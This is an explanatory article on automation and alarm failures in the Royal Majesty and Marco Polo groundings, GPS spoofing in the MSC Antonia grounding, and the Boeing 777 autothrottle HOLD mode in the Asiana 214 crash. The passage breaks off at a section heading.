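Before Majesty Cruise Line moved the GPS antenna, the crew had often dealt with spells of poor reception, which they called chopping. They had learned by trial and error to switch the autopilot from NAV mode, which followed the planned track, to COURSE mode, which steered a selected course, before acknowledging the position-fix alarm. This kept the radar map still and usable until reception improved. If an officer acknowledged the alarm first, the autopilot used the bad position and the map moved around.

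Lützhöft and Dekker point out that the officers were then using a map without knowing how far out of place it was. They think the crew came to believe that "a stable map is a good map", and the map was stable on the last voyage.

Chopping also gave the officers good reason to connect GPS trouble with the alarm. SOL and DR on the receiver were the primary signs that the satellite position had been lost, and the alarm was a backup, but the officers waited for the alarm. The NTSB called this a *primary/backup inversion*, in which people rely mainly on a warning device meant to back up their own checks. It had seen the same pattern in a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash at Romulus, Michigan, where the crew apparently relied on a warning system instead of checking the flaps and slats.

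The board took the idea from Wiener and Curry's *Flight-Deck Automation* (1980), a NASA paper on the human problems of automated cockpits. They asked when operators rely on warning systems as primary devices, and whether doing so is sound. Relying on the alarm this way was unsound on the Royal Majesty because the alarm could not detect this fault.

Wiener and Curry also suspected that moderately reliable equipment might be the most dangerous. People who work with very unreliable equipment expect failures and become good at coping with them, while very reliable equipment seldom fails. Equipment in between may seem highly reliable and then fail when its operators are unprepared. The ship's GPS arguably moved into this middle range when the company fixed most of the chopping but left the antenna cable exposed.

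The officers may not have been wrong to rely on the alarm. The NTSB called it inappropriate to rely solely on the alarm, but accepted that the officers probably did not know its limitation. Lützhöft and Dekker ask why anyone would install a warning system that the crew is not supposed to rely on. Presumably, an alarm can relieve the crew of watching for the faults it detects, but then someone has to teach them which faults it misses, which the officers' training did not do.

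Chopping also explains the second officer's behavior less well than his colleagues', because he joined the ship more than two months after the antenna was moved. He had trained for two weeks with the navigator and one week with the chief officer, so he may have picked up their trust in the alarm without much of the experience it was based on.

### The NTSB's explanation and the crew's point of view

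The NTSB gave a four-part probable cause: the watch officers' overreliance on the automated features of the bridge system, Majesty Cruise Line's failure to train them adequately, deficiencies in the system's design, implementation and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act after several cues that the ship was off course. The contributing factors it named were inadequate international standards for training officers and for designing, installing and testing such systems. It ruled out fatigue. The second officer had slept about seven hours after his previous night watch and napped for two more before this one.

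Officers received little training on the bridge system. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator courses, but Majesty Cruise Line bought none, and no international rule required it to. New officers learned on the job, mostly in routine conditions, without a checklist or exam. The system's manual warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that worked faultlessly.

The board's account of the radar map is probably the most useful part of its explanation. The map was detailed, easy to read and in front of the officers for most of their watch, and it always showed the ship on its track. The board cited research into how people weigh evidence and argued that such a prominent display biased the officers' decisions, so that they were in effect "sailing the map display". The second officer's response fits this argument, because when the BB buoy failed to appear, he wondered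 whether the radar had missed it but did not question the map.

Lützhöft and Dekker start from the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do reasonable things given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. They ask why each action made sense to the officers at the time, and object that listing what the officers should have done does not explain what they did. As far as the second officer knew, he was taking the ship safely to Boston, so in their view he was not passing up chances to avoid a grounding. He had seen everyone else rely on the same map. The master had looked at the ship's progress several times without correcting anything, which the officers could easily have taken as approval.

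The master and his officers reassured each other. He was satisfied partly because they reported the buoys, and they could take comfort from his visits. But on June 10 all of them were relying on the same GPS receiver.

This reading fits the chief officer well, who had found an echo exactly where he expected one, but it fits the second officer less well. Lützhöft and Dekker write that there were no warnings, meaning that nobody on the bridge recognized any. But by 22:15 the second officer's lookouts had reported high red lights and white water ahead, and he had failed to find a buoy. Each of these may have had an innocent explanation, but together they should have prompted him to check the ship's position. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that he may have thought the lookouts reported too much, or that rank or culture interfered, but they offer no evidence for either.

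Other writers have criticized the NTSB from opposite sides. *When Technology Leads Us Astray* (2007) questions the idea of overreliance and argues that the investigation examined the operators more carefully than the designers. In *Professional Mariner*, the former naval navigator Jim Austin complains that the NTSB concentrated on automation almost to the exclusion of basic navigation. Both complaints are somewhat unfair to the full report, in which the NTSB examined the equipment's design at length and criticized the officers' watchkeeping in detail. They are stronger as criticisms of the probable cause statement, which names neither manufacturer and barely mentions ordinary navigation.

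### The report of a buoy nobody had seen

The second officer testified that he told the master he had seen the BB buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and because the radar had perhaps not reflected the buoy. Mode confusion can explain why he believed the ship had passed the buoy, since he thought the GPS was giving satellite positions. It does not explain why he said he had seen it, because an officer with the same false belief could have told the master that the buoy had not appeared but that the GPS showed the ship on track.

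Lützhöft and Dekker suggest a more charitable interpretation: the buoy stood for a position to the second officer, so reporting it may have meant much the same to him as reporting that the ship had reached that position. This is harder to accept because the master asked him twice whether he had seen BB, rather than whether the ship had passed it. The second officer had sighted the buoys by eye and on radar on earlier trips, so he knew what seeing one meant.

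He may have been unwilling to admit a lapse. The bridge procedures required him to notify the master immediately if a navigation mark did not appear by the expected time, and he had not done so. He was also new to the ship. This is only a guess, and his testimony does not settle it. The NTSB concluded that he had deliberately misinformed the master.

The master's question was a good one, because an actual sighting of the BB buoy would have been evidence of the ship's position that did not come from the GPS. The false report was harmful because it seemed to support the map independently, but the second officer had based it on the GPS. The master later gave two reasons for not checking the position himself: his officers had reported seeing BA and BB, and the map showed the ship on its track.

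At 21:45, the ship was still 40 minutes and about 9 miles from grounding. If the second officer had admitted that he had not seen the buoy, the master would more likely have investigated than assumed the radar had missed it, because he had asked about both buoys repeatedly and his own procedures treated a missing buoy as a reason to call him. Nantucket was still about 16 miles away, beyond the radar's 12-mile range setting, so he would have had to check the Loran-C.

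## Ship navigation alarms since the Royal Majesty

In April 1997 the NTSB issued 28 recommendations about the Royal Majesty to nine organizations, but it had no power to enforce them. Rules for ships' bridges come mostly from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, so the board asked the US Coast Guard to take its main proposals there.

### What the NTSB asked for

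In its letter to the Coast Guard, the NTSB proposed that integrated bridge systems take positions from several independent receivers, compare them automatically, and clearly alert the crew to failures and significant differences. Manufacturers would analyze how the whole system could fail. An independent authority would certify each bridge at installation and inspect it throughout the ship's life. The board also wanted the IMO to set training standards for officers who used these systems.

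The NTSB asked the National Marine Electronics Association for an explicit way to mark dead-reckoned positions in its data standard, NMEA 0183. The agency also wanted critical alarms to sound until someone silenced them. By then, STN Atlas had begun programming its equipment for a newer version of the standard and had taken steps to keep receivers capable of dead reckoning out of its integrated systems.

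The NTSB made six recommendations to the cruise lines' association. It asked the association's members to give bridge officers formal initial and recurrent training, and to stop running navigation cables where people could damage them. It also asked that officers check positions against landmarks and soundings, and report any navigation aid they failed to see. The NTSB repeated the requests about alarms and receivers to the International Chamber of Shipping. It also asked both associations' members to analyze the systems they already had, which mattered because a bridge can stay in service for decades.

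### The rules that followed

The data standard changed first, in the late 1990s, when version 2.3 of NMEA 0183 added a mode indicator, a letter that shows how the receiver obtained its position. A means an ordinary satellite position, and E means an estimate from dead reckoning. When the position is an estimate, the receiver must also set the older status flag to invalid. Under this rule, the Royal Majesty's receiver would have sent an E with every position after its cable failed. That would have stopped the autopilot from treating estimates as satellite positions, but only if STN Atlas had programmed the autopilot to read the letter, and the company had not programmed it to read the older flag.

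In 2007 the IMO adopted revised standards for integrated navigation systems, which combine data from a ship's instruments and check its quality. These systems must compare independent sources where available and warn the crew if a check fails. The Royal Majesty's position-fix alarm made no such comparison. According to the NTSB, comparing GPS with Loran-C could have revealed the error as the ship approached Nantucket Shoals. The requirement does not help a ship with only one source of position, however, because there is nothing to compare it with.

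The 2007 standards also call for a documented failure analysis. Such an analysis could have exposed the 1995 fault if it had covered the equipment installed on the ship.

The rules for alarms came later still. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) set common requirements for how a bridge presents and handles alerts, and the Dutch government's register lists the resolution as valid from July 1, 2014. An IMO code divides alerts into emergency alarms, alarms, warnings and cautions, by how urgently the crew must respond. The International Electrotechnical Commission's matching test standard, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2018), covers all alerts presented on the bridge or transferred to it.

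*Bridge alert management*, a UK government document on approving this equipment, includes a test in which an officer silences an alert from another position on the bridge. The sound must restart after 30 seconds unless someone acknowledges the alert. The Royal Majesty's receiver chirped only briefly. An alarm that restarted like this would almost certainly have brought an officer to the chart table on the first afternoon. His response would then have depended on whether he understood the message.

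### The Marco Polo's alarms

In 2023, the ferry Marco Polo ran aground even though alarms had sounded. It was sailing overnight along the south coast of Sweden, from Trelleborg to Karlshamn, with 75 people aboard. Its electronic chart display belonged to the Nacos family, like the Royal Majesty's bridge system. SHK's *MARCO POLO* (2025), the report of the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, describes what happened when one of the ship's two GPS receivers failed.

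Just before 02:00 on October 22, a fault in the receiver's old software made its clock jump back to March 2004. The chart display and both radars rejected the receiver's data, so this time the equipment detected the bad position. The chart display and one radar switched to dead reckoning. Alarms sounded repeatedly on several systems over about ten minutes, and the crew acknowledged all of them but took no other action.

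The alarms came as the watch was changing. The outgoing second officer said he knew that one receiver had lost its position and that the other was working. He had seen similar faults before, assumed the third officer also understood the problem, and left the bridge. The lookout told the third officer that one radar had no position. The third officer saw nothing wrong on his own displays and decided that only that radar was affected.

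After the crew acknowledged the alarm, the chart display still showed that it was using dead reckoning, but only with a small yellow marking at the side of the screen. The radar intended for the officer of the watch showed the position in red, above the words "Dead Reckoned". This is a clearer example than the Royal Majesty or Asiana 214 of people noticing a change without understanding its consequences.

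The estimate was wrong partly because it included an earlier allowance for current. After the ship turned north at about 03:00, the chart display showed it drifting 2 degrees to starboard, when it was drifting 2 or 3 degrees to port. Over two hours at 17 knots, an error of 4 or 5 degrees amounts to between 2 and 3 nautical miles. The ship was supposed to pass 0.8 miles east of the island of Hanö, but it went through the sound west of the island and first struck bottom at 05:13, more than three hours after the alarms began.

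Even after the first impact, the crew were still wrong about where the ship was. The master came up because of the vibrations and checked the chart display, which showed the ship on its route. He took over the navigation, changed to hand steering and ordered a heading that put the ship hard aground 11 minutes after the first impact. The chart display then showed the ship drifting in water 30 meters deep, and the crew thought they had lost propulsion.

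The second GPS receiver had worked all night. It supplied the ship's automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts a ship's identity and position, so the Marco Polo was sending other ships its correct position while its officers looked at a false one. The officers could have used that receiver for navigation just by turning a selector switch at the chart table. The NTSB had wanted a system to compare its receivers automatically, which would have helped that night.

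SHK blamed the ship's inadequate procedures for navigating after a loss of GPS and named the crew's reliance on a single method as a contributing cause. It also found weaknesses in training. The master and third officer had taken a general course on electronic charts, but they had learned this system on board from a three-page checklist. The manufacturer sold a 16-hour online course with a test, but the company did not offer it to them. Majesty Cruise Line had not used STN Atlas's courses either.

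The company has since fitted two new receivers that switch over automatically if one fails. Automatic switching between the old receivers would probably have prevented the grounding, because they were different models and only one had the date fault. Two receivers of the faulty model, running the same software, would have failed at the same moment.

The Marco Polo's bridge mixed old and new equipment, so its grounding is better evidence about alarms that rely on a person to respond than about the IMO's alert standard. The standard also has critics. According to IMPA (2026), the international association of maritime pilots, an IMO sub-committee working on engine-room alerts rejected the current approach to bridge alerts and concluded that a better one was needed. IMPA had argued its case in those discussions and welcomed the decision.

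### The MSC Antonia and the Red Sea interference

Satellite navigation can fail by accident, through a faulty cable or clock, but people can also interfere with it on purpose. *Jamming* drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position, much as the Royal Majesty's did in 1995. *Spoofing* replaces the signals with stronger counterfeits. The receiver then calculates a false position and marks it valid because it detects no fault.

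The best-known grounding linked to spoofing is that of the MSC Antonia, a 304-meter container ship that ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on May 10, 2025, on its way from Sudan. It stayed aground for more than five weeks. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) quotes a captain at the ship-tracking company Pole Star Global who attributed the accident to "jamming", but he described spoofing, in which the GPS unit accepts fake signals as genuine.

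"Confirms" is too strong, because Pole Star worked from tracking data, not from the ship's own recordings or interviews with its crew. No official investigation report appears to have been published. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* noted that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause.

The evidence of interference is nevertheless strong. The day before the grounding, the UK's maritime security office for the region warned of disruption lasting several hours between Jeddah and Port Sudan and said ships had to rely on backup methods, according to The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim of GPS* (2025).

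Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) provide the best technical evidence in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, a Georgia Institute of Technology study of AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels. They looked for groups of ships whose reported positions jumped in physically impossible ways at the same time and place. In January 2025, ships near Port Sudan appeared to jump onto straight lines tens of kilometers long. The MSC Antonia's false track in May followed the same latitude to the fifth decimal place, or to within about a meter. A match that close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same source was probably still operating, or operating again.

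Even the site of the grounding was uncertain at first. Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* put it about 100 nautical miles south of Jeddah, while Shipping Telegraph's *MSC Antonia still stranded after running aground off Jeddah* put it about 20 miles to the northwest. Pole Star attributed the southern AIS positions to interference, so Riviera's report may well have relied on a false position.

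### What the MSC Antonia's crew knew

The tracking data shows what the MSC Antonia broadcast, but not what its officers saw, which receiver supplied their chart, or whether they had read the warning. The chart may have differed from the broadcast, as it did on the Marco Polo, where the AIS and the chart display used different receivers and disagreed for hours. Spoofing would normally affect every GPS receiver on a ship, so the MSC Antonia's chart was probably wrong too, but this is an inference.

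The false positions did not necessarily deceive the crew. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that one of the AIS positions before the grounding was some 80 km inland. If the chart display had shown the ship there, the officers could hardly have believed it. They may have known that GPS was unreliable and then misjudged the ship's position by other means, or they may have trusted GPS again once it showed a plausible position. Nothing published so far establishes which happened. Data from the ship's voyage recorder, if investigators have it, would be much better evidence than the AIS track.

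If spoofing did deceive them, it would not strictly be mode confusion, because an officer who believed the receiver was in its normal satellite mode would have been correct, even though the signals were false.

### Which checks survive a false signal

Most of the changes since 1995 help a crew notice that the satellite position is missing. The table shows how these changes perform when the position is wrong.

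| Check | Signal lost, by a fault or jamming | False signal, by spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the status flag and mode indicator | Reveals the loss | Defeated, because the position is marked valid |
| Alarm for loss of position | Sounds | May never sound |
| Comparing two GPS receivers | Reveals a fault in one; jamming can silence both | Usually defeated, because both receive the same false signals |
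| Comparing GPS with the ship's own dead reckoning | Reveals the loss if the receiver stops sending positions | Catches a sudden jump, may miss a slow drift |
| Checking against radar, landmarks or depth | Still works | Still works |

Comparing a ship's reported position with dead reckoning is a more useful check than its performance on the Royal Majesty suggests. Raymaker and colleagues used a similar method. They predicted each ship's next position from its speed and course, and flagged any reported position more than 5 km from the prediction. Even with a limit that wide, an alarm on the bridge should sound at once if the GPS position jumps tens of kilometers sideways.

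An attacker could get around such an alarm by starting the false position at the ship's true position and moving it away at half a knot. The autopilot would respond as it would to an ordinary current, steering to keep the false position on the planned track and taking the real ship about two miles off it in four hours. The interference reported so far has mostly been much cruder. According to Schuler, the tracking company Windward found that affected ships' positions jumped by an average of 6,300 km in early 2025. But methods that look for large jumps cannot find slow spoofing, so Raymaker and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They found 31 areas of persistent abnormal positions in about ten weeks of data, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing.

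One of those areas was the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the 2026 war with Iran brought widespread GPS interference to the Persian Gulf. Officers could use maps of such areas to see in advance where to distrust their receivers, but they would still need another way to find the ship's position. In May 2025, after masters reported effects on GPS, AIS and electronic charts, MSCIO (2025), a maritime security center for the Indian Ocean region, advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional non-electronic methods.

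The NTSB's request for several independent receivers should now be read as requiring receivers that use different position sources. In 1997 the obvious second source was Loran-C, but the United States shut down its Loran-C stations in 2010. A second GPS receiver is a poor substitute, because spoofing would probably affect both receivers in the same way. eLoran, a land-based system, could again provide a position without satellites. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reports that the UK government is urging the IMO to approve eLoran as a source for commercial ships' electronic navigation.

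## How the Boeing 777's autothrottle stopped controlling Asiana 214's speed

On Asiana 214, unlike on the Royal Majesty, the mode change resulted from the crew's actions. About seven seconds after the pilot flying selected a new autopilot mode, the autothrottle was in HOLD. All the equipment had worked as Boeing designed it. The way a 777's automatic systems use pitch and thrust helps explain why this left nobody controlling the speed.

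### Two ways to hold a speed

Pilots select targets such as speed, altitude and rate of descent on a shared mode control panel. The *autopilot* moves the aircraft's control surfaces to meet those targets. The *flight director* calculates the pitch and bank needed to meet them but only displays the results, as bars on each pilot's main screen that a pilot can follow by hand. The *autothrottle* moves the thrust levers. Pilots can turn off the autopilot and leave the autothrottle on, as the pilot flying did at San Francisco.

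Either pitch or thrust can control speed. An aircraft slows when its nose rises and speeds up when its nose drops, so the autopilot can hold a speed by changing pitch while thrust stays fixed. Pilots call this "speed on elevator", after the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. In "speed on throttle", the autothrottle holds the speed by changing thrust, which leaves pitch free to keep the aircraft on a path, such as the approach to a runway. According to the NTSB's accident report, quoted in Albright's *case study asiana airlines 214*, the 777's autothrottle controls speed only in SPD mode.

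Flight level change speed (FLCH SPD) is a mode for climbing or descending to a selected altitude. Pitch holds the selected speed, and the autothrottle sets the thrust for the climb or descent. In a descent, the autothrottle normally moves the thrust levers back to idle, then changes to HOLD and cuts power to the motors that move them. It also changes to HOLD, in a climb or a descent, if a pilot overrides it by moving the levers by hand.

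| Autothrottle mode | What controls speed | What moves the thrust levers | Can wakeup add thrust at low speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | The autothrottle, with thrust | The autothrottle | Not needed, because the autothrottle is already holding the speed |
| THR, during FLCH SPD | Pitch, through the autopilot or a pilot following the flight director | The autothrottle | No |
| HOLD, during FLCH SPD | Pitch, through the autopilot or a pilot following the flight director | Only the pilot | No |
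| None (disconnected but still armed) | Pitch or thrust, depending on how the pilot is flying | Only the pilot | Yes, with some exceptions |

HOLD is a routine mode and does little harm while the autopilot is on, because the autopilot keeps controlling the speed with pitch. It becomes dangerous when a pilot turns off the autopilot and raises the nose to stay on a path to the runway. With the engines at idle, pitch can't hold both the speed and the path for long, so a pilot has to push the thrust levers forward.

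The name of the mode may add to the confusion, because an autothrottle in HOLD does not maintain anything. When pilots select a heading or altitude "hold", the automation actively maintains that heading or altitude, as Uplinker (2024) points out in *777 THR mode logic*, a post on a pilots' forum.

### An earlier spell in HOLD

Flight 214 had been in HOLD earlier in the approach without losing speed control. When the controller cleared it for a visual approach at 11:21:49, the plane was descending in FLCH SPD at about 211 knots, with the autopilot controlling its speed.

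The controller then told the crew to slow to 180 knots and keep that speed until five miles from the airport. The pilot flying selected a lower speed, and the autopilot raised the nose to slow the aircraft. This reduced the descent rate from about 900 to 300 feet per minute, and the aircraft drifted above its proper path. The pilot flying could have used the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, to slow down while still descending quickly, but he did not. The NTSB thought he did not promptly recognize the drift.

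At 11:23:57 he changed to vertical speed mode (V/S), in which the autopilot holds a selected rate of descent. Pitch now controlled the descent rate and could not also control speed, so the autothrottle automatically changed from HOLD to SPD. If he noticed the change, it would have fit his belief that the autothrottle was always working.

He selected a descent of 1,000 feet per minute, too slow to regain the path, and only briefly increased it to 1,500. At five miles, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high and flying at 174 knots, so he had to lose height and speed together. When Boeing and FAA test pilots later flew the approach in a simulator from that point, they could not stabilize it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's maximum descent rates. A mode he expected to bring the aircraft down faster would have been tempting.

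### From FLCH SPD to HOLD

After passing the final approach fix, 5.4 miles from the runway, the pilot flying selected an altitude of 3,000 feet, which the aircraft would climb to if the crew abandoned the landing. This was a normal precaution, and it had no immediate effect because the autopilot was in V/S mode and kept the aircraft descending.

The table compares what the automation did next with what the pilot flying apparently believed. The times come from the NTSB's account in Albright, and the beliefs come from the pilot's interviews and from what the investigator William Bramble told Rosenkrans.

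| Time | Pilot's action | State of the automation | Pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 11:25:46 | Selects 3,000 feet | Autopilot in V/S, autothrottle in SPD; the descent continues | The setting is ready for a go-around |
| 11:26:26 | Selects FLCH SPD | Autothrottle changes to THR; the nose rises and the levers move forward for a climb to 3,000 feet | Thrust will drop and the aircraft will descend faster |
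| 11:26:29 | Disconnects the autopilot | Flight director stays in FLCH SPD | The aircraft is not doing what he intended, and flying by hand will fix it |
| 11:26:33 | Gets the levers back to idle | Autothrottle changes to HOLD | The autothrottle will control the speed again when he lets go |
| 11:26:38 | Selects 137 knots | Autothrottle stays in HOLD; only the flight director uses the new speed | The autothrottle will keep the aircraft at 137 knots |

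The evidence is weakest for what the pilot flying was thinking when he selected FLCH SPD. He told investigators that he had considered pressing the button to descend faster but could not remember whether he did. The flight data recorder shows the mode change, and Bramble concluded that he had apparently forgotten selecting 3,000 feet less than a minute earlier. His belief that the autothrottle was always working is better documented. He said it would resume controlling the speed after a pilot moved the levers and released them. He also thought it made no difference whether he had pressed the FLCH button, because by then he was flying by hand.

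That last belief may have been the most damaging. Disconnecting the autopilot stopped the automatic climb but did not cancel FLCH SPD. The flight director stayed in that mode, so the autothrottle still operated as if someone were controlling the speed with pitch.

The forgotten altitude explains why the aircraft tried to climb, but the autothrottle could have entered HOLD even without that mistake. If the pilot had first selected an altitude below the aircraft, FLCH SPD would have brought the levers to idle, as he wanted, and the autothrottle would still have changed to HOLD. The autopilot would have controlled the speed until he disconnected it to land by hand. Unless he also changed the mode, he would then have had much the same problem, with neither system controlling the speed. Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member and later its chairman, wrote in an article for Informa Markets that more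 experienced 777 pilots called this the "FLCH trap". According to AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014), pilots are not advised to select FLCH SPD on final approach.

The other pilots had little chance to notice the change. Asiana's procedures required the pilot flying to announce the new mode, but he did not. The instructor captain was waiting for the speed to fall below 170 knots so he could extend the flaps to flaps 30, their landing setting. He moved the flap lever just as the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot.

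HOLD then appeared on both pilots' displays, indicating that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed. A green box surrounded the word for the first ten seconds, and the word stayed on the displays after the box disappeared. While the box was showing, the instructor said "speed", and the pilot flying named a target of 137 knots, selected it and asked for the flight director to be turned off.

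### Wakeup and its exception

The pilot flying was also relying on wakeup, as he expected the autothrottle to add go-around thrust when the airplane slowed to a minimum speed. He compared this to *alpha floor*, a low-speed protection on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain.

Cox, citing Boeing, writes that at flaps 30 wakeup engages the autothrottle if the airspeed stays more than 8 knots below the reference landing speed for one second. Flight 214's reference speed was 132 knots, so the threshold was 124 knots. If the speed fell steadily between the recorded values of 130 and 122 knots, it passed 124 about 21 seconds before impact, and wakeup would have engaged one second later, about 20 seconds before impact. This agrees with the NTSB's finding, which Sumwalt quotes in Informa Markets, that wakeup would likely have increased power at about that time if it had been available.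 The board thought this might have prevented the accident.

Wakeup could work even after a pilot had disconnected the autothrottle, but not when the autothrottle was in HOLD. The likely explanation is that arming the autothrottle is separate from activating it. Two switches on the mode control panel arm it, which allows it to engage. A separate switch on the thrust levers disconnects it but leaves it armed.

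According to what appears to be the 777 manual's description, which Uplinker reproduces, the autothrottle can protect against a stall when "armed and not activated". If a pilot has disconnected the autothrottle at the levers, it meets that condition, so wakeup can activate it. An autothrottle in HOLD does not meet the condition because it is already in an active mode, even though its motors have no power. This is an inference from the manual's wording, but it fits Sumwalt's account of how the two cases differed.

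According to the same text, wakeup also does not work in FLCH or below 100 feet on approach. If that wording is exact, disconnecting the autothrottle alone would not have restored the protection on flight 214, because the flight director was still in FLCH SPD. The 100-foot limit would not have mattered, because the aircraft was still above 200 feet when its speed fell below the threshold.

Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could temporarily change thrust by moving the levers. In older models, Cox explains, they had to disengage the autothrottle to do this. HOLD left thrust where the pilot put it. John Cashman, a retired Boeing test pilot, gave a more general reason at the NTSB's hearing in December 2013. He said Boeing tries not to override the pilot but to "let him be the decider", according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News. Cox told the board that all Boeing's widebody aircraft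 had used the same autothrottle logic since the 767 in the early 1980s, according to AIN.

Pilots have also suggested a technical reason for leaving wakeup out of FLCH SPD. An anonymous poster on an airline pilots' forum argued that pitch already controls speed in that mode, and that pitch and thrust cannot both control it (cougar, 2014).

This makes sense while the autopilot is on or a pilot is following the flight director, but not after the pilot stops following it, as happened on flight 214. Cashman's principle does not fully explain the exception either, because wakeup overrode a pilot who had deliberately disconnected the autothrottle but not one who might have put it in HOLD without knowing.

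### The flight director switches

Once the autothrottle is in HOLD during FLCH SPD, it stays there until one of these things happens:

- The aircraft reaches the selected altitude.
- A pilot selects a new pitch mode or autothrottle mode.
- A pilot turns off the autothrottle's arm switches.
- A pilot pushes the thrust past its limit.
- The autopilot and both flight directors are off together.

Flight 214 was descending away from its selected altitude of 3,000 feet, so it would not leave HOLD by reaching that altitude. Selecting V/S again would have ended HOLD, as it had about two and a half minutes earlier. The crew came closest to ending HOLD through the flight directors, though they didn't intend to.

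Each pilot has a flight director with its own switch. The flight director's bars are unnecessary on a visual approach and can be distracting. Asiana's crews had an informal practice on these approaches of turning both switches off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. At 11:26:40 the pilot flying asked for "flight director off", and three seconds later the instructor turned off the pilot flying's switch. Both pilots later said that the instructor had followed the usual practice, but data from another onboard recorder shows that his own switch stayed on.

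If the instructor had turned off his own switch even briefly while the other was off, he would have cleared FLCH SPD. According to NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the autothrottle would then have returned to SPD and maintained the approach speed of 137 knots. The pilot flying had selected that speed about five seconds before the instructor moved the switch. The aircraft was still faster than that, so the thrust levers would probably have stayed near idle at first. The autothrottle would have needed to add thrust when the speed reached 137 knots, about 35 seconds before impact.

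This counterfactual is more certain than most because it depends on how the equipment worked, not on how quickly a person would have reacted. The landing might still have been poor, since the aircraft was still descending too fast, but the autothrottle would have been controlling the airspeed, as the pilots thought it was.

They would also have been lucky, because Boeing's operations and training manuals for the 777 did not mention cycling the flight director switches, according to the NTSB slides, and Asiana's crews did not do it to restore speed control. The habit may even have hidden the problem on other flights. A crew that used FLCH SPD and later turned both switches off would have regained automatic speed control without realizing they had lost it. No one has shown that this happened, but it would have given pilots another reason to believe that the autothrottle was always working.

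### What the manual and the lessons left out

Boeing's manual included the exception to wakeup, but a pilot could easily fail to apply it. The text that Uplinker reproduces lists FLCH as a mode in which the autothrottle will not activate by itself, and mentions HOLD only in a note about VNAV SPD, another descent mode. To recognize the danger on flight 214, a pilot also had to know that FLCH SPD remained active after someone disconnected the autopilot and turned off one flight director. The pilot flying thought the FLCH button no longer mattered once he was flying by hand, so he could have read the sentence about FLCH without applying it to himself.

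Sumwalt made much the same criticism at the board's meeting in June 2014. AOPA's *The human must be the boss* (2014) reported him as saying that a pilot could work out the rule by piecing the documentation together, but that "nowhere in the documentation is it clear". His later article goes too far in suggesting that Boeing's manuals did not mention the situation at all. The airline's chief 777 pilot told investigators that the manual mentioned the lack of low-speed protection in HOLD, although the training curriculum did not, and that he thought Asiana's pilots knew about it.

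Boeing had already written a plainer warning for the 787, which has similar autothrottle logic, after test flights raised the same concern. According to the Lincoln Daily News, Boeing warned in the 787 manual that the autothrottle would not activate in certain modes "even during large deviations from target speed". The 777 manual covered the point more briefly.

Cox found that Asiana's training slides left out the exception, and that its simulator session on wakeup did not show how HOLD could prevent it. In that session, pilots saw the feature rescue an aircraft whose autothrottle was off. They could reasonably have concluded that it would also work with the autothrottle on, which would seem safer.

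In his article, Sumwalt says the pilot flying was "astonished" at what the demonstration showed the aircraft could do. AOPA had reported in 2014 that the pilot was "astonished" at the loss of speed in the accident. Sumwalt was writing years later, so it is unclear which version is right, but the pilot's other statements leave little doubt that he trusted the feature.

A ground instructor at Asiana had encountered the exception three times on approaches and had warned his students about it, including the pilot flying. He called it an "anomaly", which suggests an occasional fault, but it was a rule that applied every time. Sumwalt thought the instructor might have mentioned it only in passing. The instructor believed the manual should carry a more explicit warning, but Cox told Rosenkrans that Asiana neither changed its own manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

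Some other instructors at the airline also did not fully understand the system. Investigators described a sequence very like the accident to four captains who supervised new 777 pilots on passenger flights, and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two correctly said that it would go into HOLD and stay there until the pilot chose another pitch mode. One did not know, and the fourth thought it would remain in SPD and push the levers forward again when the pilot let go, which is close to what the pilot flying believed. A simulator instructor who had taught Asiana's pilots since 2006 said he learned that HOLD removed the low-speed protection only when Boeing updated the manual in 2012.

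These answers make the pilot's belief look less like a personal failing, although he told investigators that he was not confident in his understanding and needed to study more. He was also still at a stage when many pilots are unsure of the automation. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 percent of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of an autoflight system until they had flown with it on the line for about three months. They estimated that 42 percent of their knowledge of it came from that experience.

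The pilot flying had begun his supervised passenger flights in the 777 less than three weeks before the accident. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that he had flown eight legs and 33.5 hours, and that all his approaches had used the instrument landing system, which guides an aircraft down to the runway. At San Francisco, the system's vertical guidance was out of service, so he had to judge the descent himself.

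## Asiana 214's final approach and the late go-around

All three pilots in the cockpit were experienced, but two were new to their roles. The pilot flying, aged 45, had 9,684 flight hours but had begun training on the 777 only in March 2013. The instructor, aged 49, had 3,208 hours in the 777. He commanded the flight and monitored the approach from the right-hand seat. He had qualified as an instructor only on June 12, and Lacagnina reports that this was his first flight in that role. The third pilot, a relief first officer, took the observer's seat behind them at about 11:12. The instructor asked him to watch carefully and tell them at once if he saw anything strange, according to the NTSB's cockpit voice recorder transcript in Gregor's *Group Chairman's Factual Report of Investigation* (2013).

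Three other instructors had already flown with the trainee who was the pilot flying on flight 214. One rated him above average, one remembered nothing unusual, and one found him badly organized and poor at monitoring the flight. The third instructor was not too worried, because the trainee still had many supervised flights to complete. According to the NTSB slides, the flight 214 instructor's simulator training had been very structured, and his preparation had not included supervising a trainee on a passenger flight while a more experienced instructor watched him.

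### A visual approach that started too high

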